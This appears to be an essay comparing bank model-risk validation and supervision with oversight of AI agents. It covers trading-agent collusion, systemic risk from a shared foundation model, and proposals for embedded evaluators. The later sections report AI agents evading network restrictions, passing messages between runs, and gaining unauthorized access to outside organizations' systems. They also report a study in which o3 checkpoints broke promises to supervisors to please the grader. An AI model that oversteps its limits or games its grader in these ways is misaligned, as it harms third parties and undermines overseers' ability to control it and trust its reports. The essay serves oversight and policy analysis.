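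The futures regulator, the CFTC, disagreed about the cause. Its *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributes the crash to an unprecedented change in investors' perceptions and denies that interacting trading strategies started it. The task force's own figures give this some support. London was already down 10% by midday on October 19, before New York opened, and portfolio insurers accounted for only about $6 billion of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded that day. But the task force also thought that news had started the decline. It claimed that forced selling made the decline much worse, and the gap between what the formulas required insurers to sell and what they managed to sell is good evidence for that.

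Shared methods caused trouble again in August 2007. Khandani and Lo, cited by Aldridge and Krawciw, found that when one or more large computer-driven share portfolios had to sell, losses spread to many funds that had no formal connection to one another but had independently built similar portfolios.

### Agents that learn in the same market

The investors of 1987 followed fixed formulas, but learning agents might also adapt to one another. Some researchers worry that these agents could learn to avoid competing. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market.

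Two informed traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. They place orders alongside noise traders, who trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total order. Another group of investors trades on price alone. An informed trader that buys more on good news takes profit from its rival but raises the price for both, so the two would earn more if both held back.

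Each trader uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset value and the current one. With 15 possible orders in each situation, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

$$Q(s,x)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\Big]$$

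Here $s$ is the situation, $x$ the order, $\pi$ the profit and $s'$ the next situation. The setting $\alpha$ (0.01) controls how fast the entry changes, and $\rho$ (0.95) controls how much future profit counts. The programs choose orders at random at first and gradually switch to the ones with the highest values. They can't communicate, and they have no information about who else is trading.

Dou and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. When there was little random trading, the average over 1,000 runs was about 0.75, or profits about 10% above the competitive level. A perfect cartel would therefore have earned only about 13% more than traders would under ordinary competition. Collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

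The traders reached this result in two ways:

- **Punishment.** With little random trading, the last price reveals whether a rival has traded aggressively. When the researchers forced one trader to do so for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next, and both lost money. When they removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.
- **A learning error.** With a lot of random trading, an aggressive order sometimes loses heavily by bad luck. The program then gives that order a low value and stops trying it, so it never discovers the mistake. If an order does well by luck, the program repeats it and soon corrects the value. Both traders end up too cautious, which happens to benefit both. Neither reacts if the other deviates.

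In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to using the word "collusion" for behavior without agreement or intent. The objection is fair for the learning error, but the punishment pattern is close to what economists mean by tacit collusion.

The time needed for training is a bigger reason for doubt. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during market hours, that is between about three and 8,500 years. Yang (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, asked whether anyone trains for so long, whether real conditions stay the same from one episode to the next, and whether there are enough observations. Dou and colleagues answer that firms train trading programs in simulated markets, where periods run quickly. But a program could learn this behavior there only if the simulation included rivals that were learning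 at the same time. Yang also points out that cautious learners can be beneficial. In Yang's own simulations of currency crises, Q-learning speculators attacked less often and so avoided triggering crises.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested directly for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent to deviate in the copy, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two versions. The Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, yet the rival never reacted and the deviation was profitable. Programs that ignored future periods, and so could not be deterred by punishment, restrained their trading even more. These results confirm the learning error but not the punishment. They are consistent with the theory of Dou and colleagues, which also rules out punishment when few investors trade on price alone.

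Tran and Yu also trained small language models, and one that practiced against copies of itself learned to set its order equal to the asset's value. In one market, this rule earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would earn, but the model followed the same rule when it traded alone. High profits are therefore weak evidence of collusion, and a supervisor would need to test how agents respond to one another.

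Other learning agents have also ended up with uncompetitive prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers trained by deep reinforcement learning settled on wider gaps between buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

The frozen agent in the running case is unlikely to collude, because it trained in a market with no rivals and none of its four inputs shows what another trader did. The learning error is also less likely if the bank trains the agent as in the 2018 deep hedging paper, because that method does not depend on retrying actions that once went badly. The risk would be higher for agents that keep learning from live trades in a market with only a few large participants.

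### Extending model risk to the whole system

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, try to build a general theory of such risks. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views in the monograph are their own. They start from the standard formula for expected credit losses, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how much it can affect.

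Nagaraj and Lee then consider agents built on one foundation model, a large pretrained model that many applications share. Suppose 100 such agents each fail on 1% of days, and each failure costs $1 million. The average loss is $1 million a day whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the average loss on the worst 1% of days is about $4.4 million. If a fault in the shared model makes all the agents fail together, it is $100 million. Splitting the same business among 1,000 smaller agents would reduce the $4.4 million but not the $100 million. They call this a floor that diversification cannot lower.

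Further chapters model failures that spread from agent to agent. Above a threshold, the failures keep spreading, much as the selling in the earlier example does when $k$ reaches 1. Other chapters add attackers, who have more to gain when many firms share one model. The main conclusion is that monitoring cannot remove the system-wide part of the risk, so authorities should limit dependence on any single foundation model before a failure occurs.

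This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that review cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens, which nearly implies that only prevention works. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that makes thousands of payments a minute, but it fails for a hedging agent that trades once a day, because a person has time to stop the order. Hedging agents also don't need a foundation model, so they would more likely share a vendor's market model or a price history.

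Nagaraj and Lee did not fit the theory to data. They call their numbers illustrative and name calibration as the main open problem. The monograph is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, such as how many agents depend on one model, but it can't show how large the risk is today.

### Whether differences among firms are enough

There are good reasons to think the danger from hedging agents is small. Banks choose different data, objectives and limits, and their option positions partly cancel out. Collusion weakened in Dou and colleagues' experiments as the number of traders grew. Language models also behave differently from one another. In Tran and Yu's trading market, GPT-5.5 traded at almost the competitive level, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did not adjust its trading to what the market could absorb. There is also little public evidence that banks use hedging agents, so there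 may be few that could fail together.

These differences help only if the agents' errors are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can work well with naive traders as long as their mistakes are unrelated, but that agents trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The S&P 500 has only one history, so if banks train different networks on the same decade, the training data will lack the same market conditions for all of them.

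A large fall also makes hedges more alike. In the earlier example of a fall to 80, the standard hedge was at most 221 units, even with volatility at 50%. Banks with very different volatility estimates would therefore all have sold at least 299 of their 520 units. An agent that started with 320 units would have less to sell, which is a small advantage.

Counting firms can also be misleading. Many institutions used portfolio insurance in October 1987, but three portfolio insurers made $2.8 billion of the $4 billion of futures sales on the worst day. Learned hedging agents probably add little to this risk today. The older danger remains that too many firms have sold the same options, whether people, formulas or networks choose the trades.

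### What authorities have done

So far, authorities have mostly gathered information. In October 2026, Anand and colleagues reported that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These efforts mainly concern cyberattacks and dependence on technology suppliers.

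Some earlier work dealt with trading more directly. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take correlated positions and amplify a shock. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a report that October on how authorities could monitor AI adoption, including reliance on a few suppliers. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI.

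No authority seems to have published a joint stress test of trading agents, but the Bank of England has a suitable template. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it gave about 50 financial firms the same market shock, asked what each would do, and then took their combined response into account in a second round. A similar test for hedging agents could work as follows:

1. The supervisor sends every bank the same path of index levels and volatilities.
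2. Each bank runs its frozen policies and fallback rules on the path and reports the trades.
3. The supervisor adds up the trades, estimates their effect on prices and adjusts the path.
4. The banks run the new path, and the process repeats until the path stops changing.

In the example with $250 billion of options, an initial fall of 1% would become 1.2%, then 1.24%, then 1.248%, close to the final 1.25%. If the fall kept growing without levelling off, that would be a warning that hedging could turn a fall into a crash.

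This is easier with frozen agents than with people, because the agents can answer any number of rounds in seconds and their answers don't change. The test would still miss hedge funds and foreign banks unless they took part. It would also depend on the supervisor's estimate of how far sales move prices, which is least reliable in a crash.

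## Judging what carries over to learned world models outside finance

Firms outside banking also train agents in simulated worlds. Robot makers and driving companies use learned models of rooms and streets, and AI developers train software agents in simulated offices, websites and computer networks. Some of those environments are ordinary software, while in others a language model simulates the customer or the website. A separate program, the grader, scores the agent's work and has much the same role as the option pricing model in the running case.

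### Three settings compared

Bank practice relies on conditions that other settings may lack, such as daily prices and examiners with a legal right to see the books.

| | Hedging agent | Driving or robotics | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon and how clearly outcomes appear | Daily, in money | At once for a dropped object or a minor crash, over years for deaths | At once for a failed task, perhaps never for hidden damage |
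| Independent data | Forty quarters in ten years | Hundreds of repeat trials for a robot arm, few fatal crashes | Unlimited practice tasks, few serious incidents |
| Whether the world changes or answers back | Changes, but barely reacts to small trades | Constant physics, but other drivers react | Users, attackers and other agents all react |
| Whether capital can pay for the harm | Usually | Property damage yes, injuries only in part | Small losses yes, a large attack on other firms no |
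| Safe fallback | The delta hedge | Usually stopping or pulling over | Shutting the agent down, if the developer can find every copy |
| Access for a supervisor | By law | Crash reports and recalls for cars, less for robots | Mostly by the developer's consent |

Outcomes help a validator only if the harm happens often enough to measure. US roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driving system would need about 250 million miles without a death before its maker could be 95% confident that it beat that rate. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take five years to drive that far, and the result would apply only if the software had not changed in that time. Police record more than a hundred crashes for every death, so the maker could compare ordinary crashes much sooner, but it would have to assume that fewer ordinary crashes mean fewer deaths.

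The amount of independent data depends mostly on whether anyone can repeat the trial. A robot can pick up the same cup 200 times in a week, but nobody can rerun a past quarter in the market. Software agents can repeat a practice task as often as the developer likes, but the developer wrote the tasks, and real incidents are too few to show how often serious harm will occur.

Old data is less useful when the environment reacts to the agent. Other drivers brake or swerve in response to a car, so a recording of real traffic cannot show how they would have responded to a different maneuver. Banks have the same problem with large trades. People also look for weaknesses in software agents, so last year's test results may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

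If the $10 billion book loses $134 million on a bad day, the bank's capital absorbs the loss. Insurance covers part of the losses from cars and robots. The possible losses from software agents have no such clear ceiling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The figure is a rough guess, but most of such a loss would fall on people and firms that had never dealt with the agents' developer.

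A fallback is useful only if someone can switch to it. A robot arm can usually stop, but a car on a highway has to reach the roadside first. An incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows why switching off a software agent may be no easier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had used and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

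Outside reviewers' access depends on the law. Bank examiners have it by statute, and the US road safety agency can order recalls and began collecting crash reports on automated vehicles in 2021. AI developers mostly decide which reviewers get access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites one exception, an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

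### A robot simulator checked against real trials

Robotics comes closest to supplying the evidence a bank validator would want. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, published by Google DeepMind in December 2025, reports tests of a simulator adapted from Veo, a video generator. Given a robot's planned movements, the simulator generates what the robot's cameras would see next. The researchers used it to predict how well eight versions of a robot policy would do on five tasks with a two-armed robot, then compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately predicted which versions would do better than others, both in ordinary scenes and in scenes with new objects or backgrounds.

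If the 1,600 trials were split evenly, each version would get 200, enough to measure its success rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A bank would need 50 years to collect 200 separate quarters.

The test was easier than the one the hedging agent faces in two respects. First, a simulator could pass by ranking policies correctly, even if it got their success rates wrong. If the true rates of three policies were 50%, 70% and 90%, a simulator that gave 30%, 50% and 70% would rank them perfectly but put the best one's failure rate at 30% instead of 10%. Second, the policies had not trained in this simulator, so they had no chance to exploit its errors. A company that then trained robots in it would have to compare it with reality again afterwards.

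### Keeping an inventory of things that change

A model inventory works only if each model stays the same long enough for its entry to remain accurate, and if someone can state the model's purpose. A frozen hedging policy meets both conditions, and so can a car or robot if its maker records which software each machine runs and which simulator that software was trained in.

Software agents meet these requirements less well. In *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, Juneja and Sane (2026) contrast AI with a bank's traditional credit scorecard, a short list of factors with fixed weights that a supervisor could trace to the bank's own documents. Firms now rent models that keep changing. A developer at least owns its model, but a validator has little idea which conditions to test when an agent's purpose is as broad as "help with office work".

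The model inventory is the easiest part of bank practice to copy, because it needs no outcome data and no agreed theory of risk. A developer could list each training environment and grader with its version, as a bank lists its market and pricing models, and record which versions of the agent trained with them. If a grader later turned out to reward cheating, the developer would know which agent versions to recheck.

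Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar record for decisions, which the company would write before it acts. It would include who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision. It would also cover early choices, such as which incidents the company classed as minor. That matters in the OpenAI case, where engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A list of each agent's permitted connections would have given them something to check the traffic against.

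### Finding reviewers with access and authority

Independent reviewers must understand the system, see enough of it and be able to get it changed. They need the least access where outcomes are visible. For example, an outside laboratory can test a robot arm by watching whether it drops things, without seeing the policy's weights or training data.

Outsiders have usually tested software agents as finished models, through the kind of interface customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models and hopes to do the embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument matches the bank validator's reason for wanting the training code and the discarded versions of the market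 model.

Two recent pilots gave outsiders more access. In March 2026, one employee of METR, another testing organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several that were previously unknown. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

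Banks get far more attention from supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*.

Incentives are easier to copy than staffing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings and any other significant business between evaluator and developer. The Federal Reserve and OCC had the same concern about validators' bonuses in 2011. But independence from the developer may not be enough to win trust. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement with strong views on AI risk.

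Authority is the hardest part to supply. A bank validator with enough standing can keep a model out of use, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside evaluators of AI can only inspect and warn.

### Outcomes that the grader decides

Outcomes analysis requires an outcome that neither the model nor its developer controls. An index's closing level qualifies because it does not depend on the score a hedging agent earned in its simulator. When a software agent is trained, however, the recorded outcome is usually the grader's score, and the agent may learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task well.

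In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

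They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of this trend varied by test. Behavior changed comparatively little over the run when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader. The run included no safety training, so these figures do not describe any model OpenAI released, and o3 is old by the standards of late 2026. They are still good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency without anyone intending it.

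The result weakens any validation that relies on scores from training or from tests that resemble it. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are reward-seekers, and that reward-seekers and other models both pass a safety test 95% of the time. Half of the models that pass will still be reward-seekers, so the developer cannot use the test to tell which kind it has. Monitoring after release has the same weakness, because a monitor is another grader and a model may behave well only where it expects to be graded.

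A hedging agent can exploit its simulator too, but the bank has two advantages. The agent cannot behave differently in tests and in real trading, because the four inputs in the running case do not reveal which it is in. And a strategy that exploits one market model's errors will often fail in another, whereas pleasing the grader works in every environment that has one. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more varied training alone may therefore fail to remove the tendency to please the grader.

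Developers can look for outcomes that no grader supplies, such as whether users undo an agent's changes or find faults in its code months later. These outcomes take longer to appear, and they miss any harm that nobody notices. The paired-copy method, a form of sensitivity analysis, is also useful, but it requires the right to retrain the model, so an outsider who can only send the model questions cannot use it.

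### Limits that an agent can get around

A limit on use works only if someone can measure the boundary, the agent cannot alter the control that enforces it, and there is something safe to do at the boundary. Self-driving car companies can meet all three conditions fairly well. They restrict their cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, and a car can check its location and detect rain.

The hedging policy is even easier to contain, because its only output is a number that separate code can cap. A software agent, by contrast, can write and run programs, so it may work around such a limit. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three cases, later four, in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorized access to real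 organizations' systems.

Limits on software agents therefore need to be tested by someone trying to break them, preferably with the help of a capable agent. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators examine whether a developer's agents can bypass their restrictions. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same standard to the people in charge. They want companies to publish whether anyone has ever used or tested the authority to stop a system, and would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer. A bank that practices its switch to the delta hedge every quarter could report that practice as a test.

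### Proposals to copy bank supervision

Most proposals to learn from banks concern supervisors more than validators. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues suggested in *From Principles to Rules* that some regulators might work permanently in AI developers' offices. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision because it might best manage the risks while allowing innovation. Supervisors would have the right to demand information and wide discretion over how to act on it. In passages that Bennett quotes, this includes the power to delay or undo a model's release.

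Constant supervision by a dedicated team is expensive, and Bennett says it exists in full only for nuclear power and finance, where accidents do great damage and there are few firms or plants. Both conditions also hold for advanced AI, where Bennett counts between three and six US companies at the frontier. Supervisors would begin with a developer's own risk management and investigate further where something looked wrong, for example by trying to reproduce a surprising safety result. They would not need to be based on site, since British bank supervisors generally aren't.

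Amodei made the idea of embedded evaluators prominent in September 2026 by committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and proposed legislation that would include testing and auditing as well as embedded evaluators. The bank precedent is a loose one, because METR is a private organization that a developer invites in, whereas a bank examiner is a public official whom the bank cannot turn away.

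OpenAI also promised employee-like access, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promise. A developer can reduce voluntary access in this way without breaking any law.

An article in Lawfare discusses another precedent from finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body of securities brokers that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under SEC supervision. A similar body for AI would replace improvised measures such as the export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model until informal negotiations ended the controls.

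Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, also calls bank examination a good template for regulating AI, but he is writing about how banks use AI. Aldridge and Krawciw, who start from the 2011 guidance, likewise write about financial firms. People who write about AI developers have so far shown more interest in the idea of on-site inspectors than in the detailed work of validation.

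### Objections and replies

Bank supervisors can refer to accepted measures of risk such as VaR, but Bennett concedes that there is no agreed way to measure the safety of an AI model. Bennett argues that this favors flexible supervision, since fixed rules would need such a measure even more. That is a fair argument against fixed rules, but it leaves supervisors with only their own judgment when they challenge companies that know far more than they do. In 2012, JPMorgan's reviewers gave in to an office that was in a hurry, even though they had a number to work with.

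Discretion also makes it easier for firms to win over their supervisors, particularly when the work is confidential. The remedies Bennett takes from Wills include moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, comparing several firms on the same question, and making supervisors wait several years before working for a firm they supervised. With so few developers, comparisons would be easy to organize. The waiting period would be harder to introduce because several years away from the main employers in such a fast-moving field could end a technical career, so good candidates might refuse the job.

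Critics can also point out that supervised banks fail, as many did in 2008 and Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023. The research summarized in Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference held jointly with the banks' lobby group, partly answers this objection. It finds that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, that on-site examinations add information missing from public data, and that early intervention lowers the cost of a failure but also reduces lending. But researchers could learn this only because many banks have failed, usually after visible decline. AI supervisors would have no such record, and a dangerous capability might appear between two versions of a model.

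A related worry is that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. This would keep reviews from coming too late, but continuous assessment still needs a test that works, and reward-seeking can make a familiar test stop working.

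Supervising firms one at a time can miss dangers they share, as bank supervisors learned in 2008. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) responds to this failure by proposing two layers for AI systems that developers use internally. The first would pass warnings through a coordinator from whoever finds a fault to the people who can defend against it. The second would adapt the buffers that banks have had to build since the crisis. The first seems practical, since software firms already share reports of security flaws in much this way. The second is harder to apply to AI. A bank's buffer works because its losses and its capital are both in dollars, but a developer has no obvious reserve to draw on after an agent has copied itself to other companies' computers.

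The lack of authority remains the most serious difference from banking. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that bank supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. They propose that developers first publish who can stop a system and then give an outsider that power by contract, with legislation to follow. The first step is easy enough for one company to take alone. The second requires a company to accept delays that its rivals might not face, so companies are much less likely to take it without a law that binds them all.
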